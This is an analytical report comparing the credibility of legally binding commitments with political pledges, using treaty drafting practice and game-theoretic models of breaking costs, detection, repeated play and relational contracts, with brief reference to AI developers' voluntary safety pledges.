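# Are legal commitments more credible than political ones? Theory, evidence and the case of AI safety pledges

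## What separates a legal commitment from a political one?

Governments and companies often promise not to do things they will later be tempted to do. A state may promise to cut its emissions or not to build a weapon. An AI developer may promise not to release a system before certain safeguards are in place. Either can make the promise legally binding, through a treaty, statute or contract, or announce it publicly without making it binding. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 set emission targets in a binding treaty, while the Iran nuclear deal of 2015 consisted of political promises. AI developers have mostly announced their safety promises without making them legally binding.

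A common view is that legal commitments are more credible than political ones, a claim this report calls "the ranking". The reason given is that a party faces worse consequences for breaking a legal commitment. The legal scholar Kal Raustiala, in *Raustiala on How International Law Works* (2008), calls this the standard view among lawyers. He adds that it is hard to say what "binding" means between states, since international law lacks domestic law's means of enforcement.

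A legal commitment is a promise that creates an obligation under law, whether or not anyone can enforce it. A political commitment, or pledge, is a deliberate public promise that creates no legal obligation. Either is credible if others have reason to expect the party to keep it once breaking it becomes tempting. When a country keeps a promise to do what it was going to do anyway, others learn little about the strength of the promise.

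A promise can be legal even if nobody can enforce it. If only enforceable promises counted, the claim that legal commitments are more credible than political ones would be close to true by definition, and the comparison would exclude most of international law. For a similar reason, Abbott, Keohane and colleagues (2000), in *The Concept of Legalization*, leave compliance out of their definition of legalisation so that they can ask whether legalisation increases compliance. Courts are also unlikely ever to enforce many rules of domestic constitutional law, as Raustiala (2005) points out in *Form and Substance in International Agreements*, but lawyers still treat those rules as law.

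### How negotiators mark the difference

Foreign ministries keep lists of words that distinguish treaties from non-binding documents. Australia's list is in *Australia’s practice for concluding less-than-treaty status instruments*, a guidance note from the Department of Foreign Affairs and Trade. In an Australian treaty, "Parties" "agree" that they "shall" do something, and the text "enters into force". In a non-binding document, "Participants" "decide" that they "will" do it, and the text "comes into effect". The non-binding document also has paragraphs instead of articles, "amicable resolution" instead of arbitration, and "Signed at" instead of "Done at" in its closing line.

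American practice differs on the verb "will". In *Guidance on Non-Binding Documents*, the US State Department's Office of Treaty Affairs tells negotiators to avoid "shall", "agree" and "undertake" in a non-binding text. It also recommends against "will", which the United States believes can create a legal obligation, and suggests "should" or "intend to" instead. An Australian and an American official could therefore sign the same sentence with different understandings of whether it was binding. A document's title doesn't settle the question either. Australia usually calls a non-binding document a "Memorandum of Understanding", but the United States has signed memoranda of understanding that it considers binding.

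Wording alone does not settle whether a commitment is legally binding, as a recent case shows. On 17 June 2026 the presidents of the United States and Iran signed the Islamabad memorandum, a 14-point document meant to end the war between them. In the text reproduced in ECNS's *Read the full text of the 14-point MoU between U.S. and Iran* (2026), the two states "undertake" not to start any war against each other, the United States "undertakes" to end its sanctions, and Iran reaffirms that it "shall not procure or develop nuclear weapons". The State Department itself advises that these are words for a treaty. Yet it reported the memorandum to Congress as a non-binding instrument, according to the Congressional Research Service's *International Agreements and Non-binding Instruments* (2026).

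In international law, intent separates a legal commitment from a political one. States make treaties by consenting to them, and no higher authority prescribes the wording. A court or foreign ministry must therefore determine whether the parties meant to create a legal obligation, using the document's title and verbs as evidence. Under the US Code of Federal Regulations (2022), an undertaking counts as an international agreement only if the parties intend it "to be legally binding, and not merely of political or personal effect". The intent must be mutual. The American report on the Islamabad memorandum is good evidence of American intent but little evidence of Iran's.

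States can be mistaken about whether an agreement is binding. Scholars who think the line between binding and non-binding agreements is blurred often cite *Qatar v. Bahrain*, in which the International Court of Justice found that an exchange of notes was a treaty. Raustiala considers the case highly unusual and thinks the line is usually clear. The UN's International Law Commission is still working on the subject. In June 2026, Fife (2026), speaking for its drafting committee, presented five provisional draft conclusions on non-binding agreements.

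Legal and political commitments also differ in procedure. A state formally consents to a treaty by ratifying it, in many countries after a vote in the legislature. UN members must then register the treaty with the UN, whose database held more than fifty thousand agreements by July 2005. A pledge needs neither step. Australian memoranda of understanding, for example, bypass the country's treaty-making process. In the United States the gap has narrowed somewhat. Congress still does not have to approve non-binding instruments, but since it amended the relevant law in 2022, the Secretary of State has had to send it the texts of significant ones every month, alongside the binding agreements. Instruments made under military or intelligence authority are exempt, according to the Congressional Research Service.

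The distinction is slightly different for companies. A company can bind itself by contract, much as a state does by treaty, but a statute binds it whether or not it consents. When legislators write an industry's pledge into a statute, the statute also binds firms that never made the pledge.

### Form, precision and delegation

People who call a promise "hard" or "binding" often have several properties in mind at once. Abbott and colleagues separate three. Obligation means the parties have a legal duty. Precision means the rules define unambiguously what the parties must or must not do. Delegation means the parties have authorized someone else, such as a court, to interpret and apply the rules and to settle disputes.

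Each property can be high while the others are low. The Sherman Act, the main US competition statute, is binding but loosely worded, and the courts work out what it forbids. The Montreal Protocol of 1987, on substances that destroy the ozone layer, has precise and binding rules, but its members delegated no significant authority to carry them out. Its predecessor, the Vienna ozone convention of 1985, is just as binding, but most of it is general exhortation. The Helsinki Final Act of 1975, a declaration on security and cooperation in Europe by governments from both sides of the Cold War, was moderately precise but expressly not binding.

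Legal form is an especially poor guide to enforcement. Koremenos (2016), in *The Continent of International Law*, examined a random sample of agreements from the UN's treaty series, covering economics, the environment, human rights and security. About half had a provision for resolving disputes. The share was under a third among environmental agreements and about twice that among human rights agreements. Even these figures overstate enforcement, since a dispute provision can mean anything from a duty to consult to binding adjudication.

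A promise can be legal or political in form, and either enforced or not, which gives four cases. In the table, a promise counts as enforced if a third party has the authority to judge a breach and penalise it.

| Legally binding? | Enforced? | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | A US statute that caps emissions of a pollutant, which agencies and courts apply |
| Yes | No | The 1963 treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water |
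| No | Yes | The diamond trade's internal rules, with the trade's own institutions and sanctions |
| No | No | The Helsinki Final Act |

Lisa Bernstein, whose 1992 study Raustiala quotes, found that the diamond industry had systematically rejected state-made law and built its own system of rules. Dealers make their promises to each other rather than to the public, so these are not political commitments in the strict sense. But they show that a promise outside the law can carry a real penalty.

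Raustiala's terms differ slightly from those of Abbott and colleagues and suit the ranking better. He distinguishes an agreement's legal form, structure and substance. Legal form is whether the agreement is legally binding, which he calls a contract, or non-binding, which he calls a pledge. Structure is its provisions for monitoring the parties and dealing with breaches. Substance is what it requires of them, which can range from a deep change of policy to no more than the status quo. He leaves out precision because a precise rule is not better in itself, and the importance of precision depends on who reviews conduct under the rule.

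The two accounts also disagree about whether obligation comes in degrees. Abbott and colleagues think it does. Raustiala holds that structure and substance vary continuously, but that the legal form of an agreement is either a contract or a pledge. If he is right, the effect of switching from one to the other is well defined.

Much of the literature does not clearly separate an agreement's legal status from its other features. *Hard and Soft Law in International Governance* (Abbott and Snidal 2000) defines "hard" law as the combination of binding obligation, precision and delegation to a third party, such as a court. *The Design of International Agreements* (Guzman 2003) defines it as the treaty form alone and treats dispute resolution and monitoring as separate choices. When hard law is defined the first way, an argument that it is more credible may depend more on the courts than on the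 binding obligation.

### A simple game for testing promises

Game theory offers a way to work out when a promise is credible. The standard starting point is the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect without seeing the other's choice. If both cooperate, each gets 3 points (R); if both defect, each gets 1 (P); if only one defects, the defector gets 5 (T) and the cooperator 0 (S). Defecting scores higher whatever the other player does (5 against 3, or 1 against 0), so two self-interested players end up with 1 each when they could have had 3. Two states are in roughly this position if each could secretly build a weapon but both would prefer that neither did.

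Backward induction is a method for solving games in which the players move in turn. One starts at the last move, works out what a self-interested player would do there, and uses that answer to work out the move before. Suppose A promises to cooperate, B then chooses whether to cooperate, and A moves last. If B has cooperated, A gets 5 by breaking the promise and 3 by keeping it, so A would break it. B anticipates this and defects, and both get 1. The promise has no effect because it doesn't change A's payoffs at the last move.

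In repeated play, the same two players meet again, so each can respond to a breach in later rounds. How much this threat matters to a player depends on the discount factor, δ, a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much the player values the next round relative to this one. If δ is 0.9, 3 points in the next round are worth 2.7 now, and 3 points in the round after that are worth 2.43.

The ranking holds in such games only if putting A's promise into law reduces A's gain from breaking it by more than a public pledge would.

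### Two versions of the ranking

The claim that legal commitments are more credible than political ones can mean two things. It can mean that the same promise, with the same parties, content and monitoring, is more credible in legal form. It can also mean that the legal commitments governments and companies actually make are more credible than their political pledges, whether because of their legal form or because of differences in content, monitoring or membership.

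Guzman accepts the first version. He assumes, without testing it, that non-binding agreements affect what states do less than treaties, all else equal. The most one can say about the distinction, he writes, is that breaking a treaty has worse consequences for the state that breaks it, all else equal. Historical cases that test this assumption are rare, though the US-Russian nuclear arms treaty of 2002 comes close. Presidents Bush and Putin had already announced deep cuts, and the treaty, in the White House's description, codified them, so the substance stayed much the same. But the US Senate and the Russian Duma also had to approve the treaty, so an all-else-equal comparison has to allow for whatever comes automatically with legal form.

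Guzman later moved towards saying that legal form hardly matters. In Raustiala's account of the later book, a treaty is like a promise on special red paper, which everyone understands to mean that the parties are serious. The overall level of commitment is what matters, and states can raise it in other ways. Raustiala partly agrees, but he objects that governments take great care over which agreements they label as binding, which would be strange if they could get the same effect by adjusting the monitoring. He suggests they may take this care because a binding agreement often has effects at home, such as the need for legislative approval, or because domestic groups want a "real" treaty.

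The care that foreign ministries take over "shall" and "will" supports him up to a point. It suggests that they expect legal form to burden them, but it doesn't show how much. Steven Ratner, whom Raustiala cites in his earlier article, suggests that many officials are unaware of the distinction or indifferent to it. Neither Guzman nor Raustiala argues that legal form makes a promise weaker, so on their accounts the first version at worst exaggerates a small effect.

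The second version is the one in dispute, and it does not follow from the first. In Guzman's account, form, dispute resolution and monitoring each make a breach more damaging to the state that commits it, and states choose them separately. He notes that most agreements, including treaties, have no mandatory dispute resolution. The comparison may therefore be between a treaty that nobody monitors and a pledge that inspectors check every month. Legal form would strengthen either one, but that does not tell us which is stronger. Negotiators may also have secured the treaty only by weakening its terms, or the states that joined may be the ones that meant to comply anyway.

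People who have to choose between law and pledges usually face the second version. For example, a legislator may weigh an AI company's published safety policy against a bill. Besides having the force of law, the bill that can pass will probably differ from the policy in what it demands, who checks compliance, and which companies it covers.

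## When does the cost of breaking a commitment make it credible?

In a one-off dealing, a promise is credible when the promiser would lose at least as much as he would gain by breaking it. The economist Schelling built much of his account of bargaining on this idea in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1980, first published in 1960), where he argued that "the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself".

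One of his examples is a buyer who values a house at $20,000 but wants to pay $16,000. The seller knows what the house is worth to him, so a refusal to go higher isn't convincing. Suppose the buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party, under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Any higher price would then leave him more than $1,000 worse off than walking away. If the seller can see the bet, she has reason to believe him.

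The same reasoning applies to promises. Schelling notes that textbooks list the "right" to be sued among the legal privileges of corporations. Companies benefit from this right, even though it looks like a liability once a lawsuit arrives. Without it, they would struggle to borrow money or sign contracts, because lenders and partners could not enforce their promises.

### The promise game

We can add a cost for breaking the promise to the earlier example, in which the player who made the promise moved last. Player 1 makes the promise, and player 2 decides whether to rely on it. As before, each gets 1 if she doesn't rely on it, and 3 if she does and he keeps his word. If she relies on it and he breaks it, he gets 5 − c and she gets 0, where c is the breaking cost, meaning the cost he can expect from breaking his word. The breaking cost doesn't include lost future cooperation with player 2,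 since they meet only once.

At the last move, player 1 gets 3 for keeping the promise and 5 − c for breaking it, so he keeps it when c is at least 2. (At exactly 2 he is indifferent, and the usual assumption is that he keeps it.) Player 2 can work this out before she chooses, so she relies on the promise when c is at least 2 and gets 3 instead of 1. If c is lower, she declines and both players get 1.

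A large enough penalty makes Player 1 better off, raising his payoff from 1 to 3. He never incurs the penalty, because he keeps the promise. A short record of fines is therefore weak evidence about a law, since it is consistent with both a penalty that works and one that nobody applies. A breaking cost of 1.9 helps neither player. Schelling makes the same point in his own examples, where a penalty too small to change what a player will do is just a loss that the player would impose on himself.

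Player 2 often won't know c. Let p be the probability she assigns to c being at least 2. If she relies, she gets 3 with probability p and 0 otherwise, which averages 3p. If she doesn't, she gets 1 for certain, so she relies when p exceeds one third. This threshold is low because she loses little in this game if she is wrong. If misplaced reliance left her with −3 instead of 0, p would have to exceed two thirds.

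Uncertainty also means that a promise can be credible and still fail. Player 2 might reasonably put p at one half, rely on the promise, and find that c was only 1. She might just as reasonably put p at one quarter and turn down a promise that player 1 would have kept. A penalty helps him win her trust only if she can see it, and Schelling describes a commitment that the other side cannot see as a needless surrender of flexibility.

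### How a pledge can beat a law

The breaking cost has three parts:

c = q(F + L)

F is the legal penalty (the fine, damages or authorised retaliation) that follows a detected breach of law. L is the loss of standing with voters, customers, staff and third parties. Both depend on q, the probability that someone notices the breach and attributes it to the right party. Schelling likewise held that enforcement requires an authority that can punish and a way to tell whether punishment is due.

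This example compares a law that carries a large fine but gets little monitoring with a pledge that many people watch. The numbers are invented but not extreme.

| | Law | Pledge | The same pledge with legal force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal penalty (F) | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Loss of standing (L) | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Detection probability (q) | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Breaking cost (c) | 1 | 2.4 | 6.4 |
| Payoff from breaking (5 − c) | 4 | 2.6 | −1.4 |
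| What player 1 does if player 2 relies | Breaks it | Keeps it | Keeps it |

The fine is larger than the loss of standing, yet player 1 breaks the law and keeps the pledge because a breach of the law is less likely to be detected. With a fine of 5, the probability of detection would have to be at least 0.4 for him to obey the law. If it stayed at 0.2, the fine would have to double to 10 for him to obey and rise to 12 to deter him as strongly as the pledge does.

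The ranking does hold if a government gives the pledge legal force and changes nothing else, as in the last column. The breaking cost then rises by q × F, here from 2.4 to 6.4. It rises for any values of q and L, provided there is some chance of detection. This supports the claim that the same promise is more credible in legal form, other things equal, but it does not show that the promise will be kept. With a detection probability of 0.2 and a loss of standing of 3, adding a fine of 5 raises the breaking cost from 0.6 to 1.6, and player 1 still breaks his word.

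Turning a pledge into law may make breaches harder to detect. A company that used to publish its test results might publish less once a regulator could use them against it. Suppose the law adds a fine of 1, but the chance of detection falls from 0.8 to 0.4. The breaking cost then falls from 0.8 × 3 = 2.4 to 0.4 × (1 + 3) = 1.6, and player 1 would now break a promise that he would have kept before.

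The wording of a promise also affects whether others can detect a breach. In one of Schelling's examples, a country agrees to stimulate exports "as much as possible", and nobody can measure whether it has done so. The parties may have to name a figure, even though the figure isn't quite what they care about. A party also loses standing only if its audience learns both what it promised and what it did, so a secret pledge puts no public reputation at stake.

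A legal penalty is easier to negotiate away than lost standing with thousands of customers. In the house example, the seller could find the third party to the bet, offer a modest sum to release the buyer, and threaten to sell at $16,000 otherwise. The third party would get nothing from a sale at that price. Schelling concludes that most contractual commitments create a payment from one party to another, and that the range of possible bargains is unchanged if everyone concerned can join the negotiation. For the same reason, F should be what a party expects to pay after any settlement, which may be well below the statutory maximum.

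### Why a credible promise may still achieve nothing

In the promise game, player 1 owes cooperation only after player 2 has relied on him. Many promises of restraint lack this protection because the two sides have to act at the same time, as in the ordinary prisoner's dilemma. Suppose player 1 commits to cooperate whatever happens, and the cost of breaking that commitment is so high that nobody doubts him. Player 2 then gets 3 by cooperating or 5 by defecting, so she defects and he gets 0. Because he expects this, he doesn't make the commitment.

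If both players committed, each would get 3. But if one has committed, the other prefers to stay free and get 5. They therefore face the same dilemma earlier, when they decide whether to commit.

*Commitment games* (Renou, 2009) analyses two-stage games in which players first restrict themselves to some of their strategies and then play the game that remains. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (Zhu, Subramanian and colleagues, 2025) points out that no unconditional commitment of this kind leads to mutual cooperation in the one-shot prisoner's dilemma. But Renou found that being able to commit can bring efficient results when the players repeat the dilemma a fixed number of times. A strategy in a repeated game is a plan that can include responses to the other player's earlier moves, so a commitment to a plan can already contain a condition.

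Unconditional promises help when the other side acts out of fear rather than temptation. Schelling imagines a country that others know is close to acquiring a decisive surprise-attack weapon. It may have reason to renounce the weapon unilaterally, if it can find a way, because a frightened enemy might otherwise strike first.

A conditional commitment, a promise to act in a certain way only if others commit or act likewise, can solve the prisoner's dilemma. *A commitment folk theorem* (Kalai, Kalai and colleagues, 2010) gives the example of a divorcing couple who can each be cooperative or aggressive. Each may hire a lawyer, and the lawyers know each other's type. Tough lawyers are always aggressive, while flexible lawyers cooperate only with other flexible lawyers.

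With the payoffs used above, each spouse gets 3 if both hire flexible lawyers. A spouse who switches to a tough lawyer, or who turns up alone and behaves aggressively, meets aggression in return and gets 1. Neither can do better by switching alone, which makes this pair of choices an equilibrium. Hiring two tough lawyers is also an equilibrium, because a spouse facing a tough lawyer gets 1 with either type. The condition therefore makes cooperation possible but does not guarantee it.

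Kalai and colleagues prove a much more general result. In any two-player game, a suitable set of commitment devices can support every feasible pair of average payoffs that gives each player at least what she could guarantee herself against a hostile opponent. The players don't have to meet again, and each can decline to commit. But the devices are mathematical constructs, and the proof doesn't show whether real institutions could supply them.

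Conditional commitments can also contradict each other. Kalai and colleagues describe two shops that each advertise a price of $500 and promise to undercut any competitor by $50. No pair of prices satisfies both advertisements. They solve this by making each commitment depend on the text of the other, rather than on the resulting price. This requires each side to read the other's commitment, which Zhu and colleagues consider impractical for many of the software agents they study. In their alternative, each player proposes an action and then decides whether to accept the joint plan, which binds only if everyone accepts. Mutual cooperation is again an equilibrium. Treaties that take effect only after a set number of states ratify them use a similar principle.

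Legal contracts are a familiar kind of conditional commitment, since each party's duty to honour the contract depends on the other's commitment to do the same. A political pledge can also be conditional. It needs a breaking cost of at least 2 for each side when the other cooperates, and each side must have some way to check that the other has cooperated. A pair of conditional pledges that meets these requirements can support cooperation where one state's binding but unconditional promise would not. However, the condition also gives each party an excuse to defect. If outsiders cannot tell who defected first, player 1 can defect and blame player 2, making it less likely that anyone attributes the breach to him. A court or inspector who can establish who defected first may therefore matter more to a conditional promise than the fine for breaking it.

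Players might also commit to payments. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2024), in *Computing Optimal Commitments to Strategies and Outcome-Conditional Utility Transfers*, note that one player may pay the other to cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma. With the payoffs used here, this is an expensive way to get mutual restraint. If player 1 commits to cooperating, he has to pay player 2 at least 2 to raise her payoff to the 5 she could get by defecting. That leaves him with at most 1, which he could get from mutual defection. He would do better to defect and pay her 1 to cooperate, which leaves him with 4.

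The ability to commit can enable extortion as well as cooperation. Landis and Schwartzbach (2024), in *Which Games are Unaffected by Absolute Commitments?*, describe a player who can hand over a coin or keep it, and an opponent who can then start a nuclear war. Because the war would ruin them both, the threat is ordinarily empty and the first player keeps the coin. But if the opponent can first commit irrevocably to starting the war unless he receives the coin, the first player hands it over. Their model generally favours whoever commits first.

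A partial commitment can even harm the party that makes it. In *The Limits of Limited Commitment*, Bizzotto, Hinnosaar and Vigier (2024) consider a firm that must commit to one of two ranges of output before it competes with a rival. In one of their examples, the firm can make about a third less profit than it would with no commitment. It accepts a range that keeps its output low because, if it chose the other range, the rival might expect it to produce even less and would increase its own output. This can happen only because the firm cannot decline both commitments.

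### When a commitment starts to bind

The games above treat the cost of breaking a commitment as fixed. In practice it often grows as a party spends money and makes plans based on its promise. Caruana and Einav's *A Theory of Endogenous Commitment* models this with two firms, an incumbent and a possible rival, before a new market opens at time 20. Until then, the firms take turns announcing what they will do, at very short intervals. Their first announcements are free, but changing an announcement at time t costs t. Apart from these costs, payoffs depend only on the firms' final choices. The incumbent's payoff comes first in each cell.

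| | Rival enters | Rival stays out |
|---|---|---|
| Incumbent fights | 2, −10 | 10, 0 |
| Incumbent does not fight | 5, 3 | 12, 0 |

If each firm could choose only once, the result would depend on who moved first. A rival who moved first would enter, and the incumbent would not fight. An incumbent who moved first would choose to fight, and the rival would stay out. When both can change their minds at a rising cost, backward induction gives a different answer:

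- After time 10, neither firm changes its choice. The most either could gain by switching is 10, which is what the rival gains by escaping a fight.
- Between times 5 and 10, a rival facing a fight would still leave. An incumbent that was not already fighting would find it too expensive to start.
- Just before time 5, an incumbent that was not fighting a rival in the market would start. Switching costs slightly less than 5, and the rival's departure raises the incumbent's payoff from 5 to 10.
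- Before that, the rival can foresee the fight and its own retreat, so it stays out from the beginning.

The incumbent gets 12, its best possible result, without fighting or paying to switch, because the rival's chance to enter profitably expires first. Entry is worth 3 to a rival that has stayed out, so after time 3 entering costs more than it brings. Retaliation remains worthwhile for the incumbent until time 5, and the rival would still give way to it until time 10, so the threat is credible whenever entry is attractive.

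The outcome changes if a fight costs the rival 2 instead of 10. The incumbent would gain 3 by ending a fight with a rival that stayed, while the rival would gain 2 by leaving. The rival is therefore the first for whom backing down is no longer worth the switching cost. The incumbent anticipates this and lets it in. When both firms have the same switching costs, the one with less to gain from backing down wins this contest. Caruana and Einav see a similar asymmetry in the race between Boeing and Airbus to build a very large airliner. Both had put resources into the project. Boeing, whose existing 747 was the closest substitute, had more to gain from avoiding competition and withdrew.

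Their model implies that a commitment begins to bind when the cost of reversing it exceeds the gain, which may be long after it is announced or signed. In the promise game, the gain from breaking the promise is 2. If the cost of breaking it started at zero and rose by 1 a year, the promise would start to bind after two years, whatever its legal form. Legal form can make a promise bind sooner, since a fine may apply from the day a law takes effect, while a reputation for keeping a particular pledge may take time to build. But a treaty that lets its members leave at short notice may bind them less in its first year than an old pledge binds a company that has organised its business around it.

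The model has limits as a guide to promises of restraint. It assumes a fixed deadline, which many such promises lack. Its result can depend on who moves first when there are three or more players, though not when there are two. It also assumes that the gain from switching between any two outcomes stays constant, whereas the temptation to break a promise may grow. Suppose the gain from breaking rises from 2 to 6 because the forbidden technology has become more valuable. The pledge in the earlier comparison, with a breaking cost of 2.4, would then fail. Adding a fine of 5, with the probability of detection still at 0.8, would raise the breaking cost to 6.4, and player 1 would keep the pledge.

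## How does repeated play change the comparison?

With the payoffs used here, a promise between parties who deal only once is credible only if the penalty for breaking it is at least 2. But governments and companies usually expect to deal with each other again. A state that breaks a trade agreement this year will still want to export next year, and by then its partners may have raised their own tariffs. The prospect of losing their cooperation can make a promise credible even if it isn't legally binding.

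### When future dealings keep a promise

Suppose both players in the ordinary prisoner's dilemma promise to cooperate, and they play round after round with no known end. Each follows a "grim trigger" strategy, cooperating until someone detects a breach and then defecting forever. A player who breaks the promise gains T − R at once and incurs the breaking cost c. With probability q the other player finds out, and both then get P instead of R in every later round. Otherwise, cooperation continues.

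Losing R − P in every later round costs δ(R − P)/(1 − δ) in today's terms, since the weights δ, δ², δ³ and so on add up to δ/(1 − δ). The player therefore keeps the promise when

T − R − c ≤ δq(R − P)/(1 − δ)

The left side is the net gain from a breach today, and the right side is the future cooperation he can expect to lose. Checking a single breach is enough, because if no single breach leaves him better off, no series of breaches does either. *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (2026) uses the same test for two agents who carry out a contract repeatedly. It proves that if the agents are patient enough, both can be relied on to comply without an outside enforcer.

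If every breach is detected (q = 1), the lowest δ that sustains cooperation is (T − R − c)/(T − P − c).

| Breaking cost (c) | Lowest sufficient δ |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0.33 |
| 2 | 0 |

A breaking cost of 1 changes behaviour only for players whose δ lies between one third and one half. More patient players would keep a promise even without the cost, and less patient ones still break it. A breaking cost of 2 is enough to make players keep the promise whatever their δ, as it is in the one-off game.

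The discount factor also reflects the chance that the relationship will end. A player who gives the next round a weight of 0.9, but sees a one-in-three chance that it won't happen, has an effective δ of 0.6. Cooperation is even harder to sustain when the players know which round is the last. With no penalty, both would defect in that round, so neither has anything to lose by defecting in the round before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. A penalty of 2 for breaking the agreement would keep both players cooperating in the last round, and therefore in all the earlier ones. Law is therefore most useful when the parties know when their relationship will end.

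The condition assumes that the agreement lapses after a detected breach, so that both players can then defect without losing c again. If the promise stayed in force, the injured player would lose c by retaliating. Against a player who defects, she gets 0 by cooperating and 1 − c by defecting, so she won't retaliate if c is above 1. With c at 1.5, the player who cheated first would get 3.5 in every round while she got 0. Tsodikovich, Venel and Zseleva (2021) point out in *Repeated Games with Switching Costs* that switching costs can sustain cooperation even over a fixed number of rounds, but can also reduce the payoff from punishing. A binding agreement should therefore let the injured party suspend its own obligations.

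Meeting the condition doesn't guarantee cooperation. If c is low and each player expects the other to defect from the first round, both will defect, no matter how patient they are.

### Why detection matters more than the size of the penalty

Since c = q(F + L), the condition can also be written as

q × [F + L + δ(R − P)/(1 − δ)] ≥ T − R

A party caught in a breach now loses future cooperation as well as facing the legal penalty and the loss of standing. When δ is 0.8, the lost cooperation is worth 8, four times the gain from a breach, so cooperation needs a detection probability of at least 2/(8 + F + L). The table gives this minimum for different penalties.

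| Penalty (F + L) | One-off dealing | Repeated, δ = 0.5 | Repeated, δ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No q is enough | 1.00 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| 8 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.125 |

In a one-off dealing, only a penalty can deter cheating. Between patient partners, a penalty of 2, which equals the whole gain from cheating, lowers the detection rate needed for deterrence only from 0.25 to 0.20. Halving the rate to 0.125 would take a penalty of 8. If the actual rate is 0.1, legislators could deter a breach with a penalty of 12, or inspectors could deter it without a penalty by raising the rate to 0.25.

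Detection has a larger effect than a fine because it multiplies every term in the brackets, while a fine adds to only one. A statute that gives inspectors access but sets no fine could therefore do more to sustain a long relationship than one that sets a fine but provides no inspectors. This comparison leaves out the money and effort each requires. Writing a larger fine into a statute takes little of either, whereas somebody has to pay inspectors and persuade the other side to let them in.

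Repetition also helps a poorly monitored law. In the earlier one-off comparison, the player broke the law (a fine of 5, with a 0.2 chance of detection) but kept the pledge (a loss of standing of 3, with a 0.8 chance of detection). If he expects to deal with the same partner again and δ is 0.8, being caught also loses him future dealings worth 8. His expected loss from breaking the law is then 0.2 × (8 + 5) = 2.6, which is enough to deter him, although it would not be at a δ of 0.5. His expected loss from breaking the pledge is 0.8 × (8 + 3) = 8.8. Both promises are therefore credible when δ is 0.8, but the pledge would survive a much larger rise in temptation.

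### When a law makes a pledge harder to keep

In economics, a relational contract is an agreement that no court enforces and that the parties keep for the sake of future dealings. The survey *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory* (2026) gives the economist Levin's standard bound on such contracts. If one party promises a discretionary bonus, the gap between the largest and smallest bonus cannot exceed δ/(1 − δ) times the extra surplus the parties get from staying in the relationship, where δ is the weight they put on next period's payoffs relative to this period's. The parties can therefore credibly promise less when their alternatives to the relationship are better.

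Law can make cooperation harder to sustain by improving the fallback. Suppose a statute sets a minimum standard of restraint that applies even if the players don't cooperate beyond it, and this raises the payoff from mutual defection from 1 to 2. When cooperation ends, each player then loses only 1 a round instead of 2. With certain detection and no penalty, the lowest sufficient δ rises from one half to (5 − 3)/(5 − 2), or two thirds. Adding a penalty of 1 for breaking the promise only brings it back to one half. The same penalty would have lowered it to one third if the statute had not raised the fallback payoff.

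Whether the statute makes the players better off depends on how patient they are. If δ is 0.4, they cannot cooperate without the statute, and it raises their payoffs from 1 to 2. If δ is 0.6, they could get 3 each without the statute but get only 2 with it. If δ is 0.8, they can cooperate either way. The statute therefore hurts only players who are patient enough to cooperate without it but not with it.

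The example also assumes that the statute doesn't change the temptation to cheat. A legal minimum may well limit how far a cheat can go. If it also cut the payoff from defecting alone from 5 to 4, the lowest sufficient δ would return to (4 − 3)/(4 − 2), or one half. Law crowds out the informal promise only if making a breakdown of cooperation less harmful raises this threshold by more than limiting the gain from cheating lowers it.

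The mechanism comes from the economics of pay. Baker, Gibbons and Murphy (1994) showed in *Subjective Performance Measures in Optimal Incentive Contracts* that a good enough explicit contract can make every implicit one infeasible, even those that would otherwise have given the best possible result. In their model, a firm can pay a worker for measured output, which a court can verify, and promise a bonus for contributions that only the firm and the worker can judge. Once the work is done, the firm is tempted to keep the bonus. If it does, the worker never trusts such a promise again but will still work under the explicit contract.

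The firm therefore pays the bonus only if being trusted is worth at least as much. In their 1993 working paper, Baker and colleagues use a discount rate r, so 1 a year for ever is worth 1/r today. If trust adds 0.04 to yearly profit and r is 8 per cent, the largest bonus the firm can credibly promise is 0.04/0.08, or 0.5. If a better measure of output raised the profit from the explicit contract alone, so that trust added only 0.02, the limit would fall to 0.25. With a nearly perfect measure, the firm would break any promise of a bonus.

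Sloof and Sonnemans (2011), in *The interaction between explicit and relational incentives*, used repeated trust games to test the theoretical prediction that a worse explicit contract supports informal cooperation better. Subjects played two versions of the game, one with lower payoffs to represent the worse contract. Cooperation was more likely in that version.

This qualifies the claim that the same promise is always stronger in legal form. A real statute usually does more than add a fine. It may also guarantee each side part of what that side previously got only by keeping the other's trust.

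### When law and trust support each other

Baker and colleagues also found the opposite effect. If the explicit contract is too crude to be profitable on its own, a firm that loses its workers' trust has to shut down. Improving the contract then makes the relationship more valuable while leaving the firm's fallback at zero, so the firm can promise a larger bonus. In one of their numerical examples, with a discount rate of 9 per cent, the two contracts are feasible only in combination over a wide range of conditions.

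In the prisoner's dilemma, a law can make cooperation easier to sustain by raising the payoff from mutual cooperation, R. If R rises from 3 to 3.5 and nothing else changes, the lowest discount factor δ that sustains cooperation falls from 0.5 to 0.375. A law might raise R by settling the easily measured part of a bargain, so that the partners gain more from trusting each other on the rest. The law's effect on an informal promise therefore depends on whether the law's benefits continue after the partners fall out.

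Baker and colleagues give Lincoln Electric, a maker of welding equipment, as an example. Its workers earned about half their pay from piece rates and the rest from a year-end bonus based on supervisors' judgement. The bonuses took half of the company's profits before tax and bonuses, so it had a strong incentive to withhold them. But the piece rates had helped make the workers unusually productive, and losing their trust would have done the company great harm. IBM, by contrast, gave up its policy of lifetime employment when the prospect of lower profits made its relationship with employees worth less. Both cases fit the model, but Baker and colleagues chose them to illustrate it, and neither isolates the effect of a contract.

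In an experiment, Lazzarini, Miller and Zenger (2004), in *Order with Some Law*, varied how often people dealt with each other and how much contracts cost them. Contracts that enforced some terms of an exchange made people more likely to honour the terms they could not enforce. This effect was especially important when repeated dealing was unlikely, which is also when the repeated-game model predicts that penalties matter most. In another experiment, Bartling, Fehr and colleagues (2025), in *The Complementarity between Trust and Contract Enforcement*, varied trust and enforcement separately and found that trust can matter more when enforcement is strong. Their explanation is that stronger enforcement can make a good outcome possible without making it certain, and people reach it only if they expect each other to behave well.

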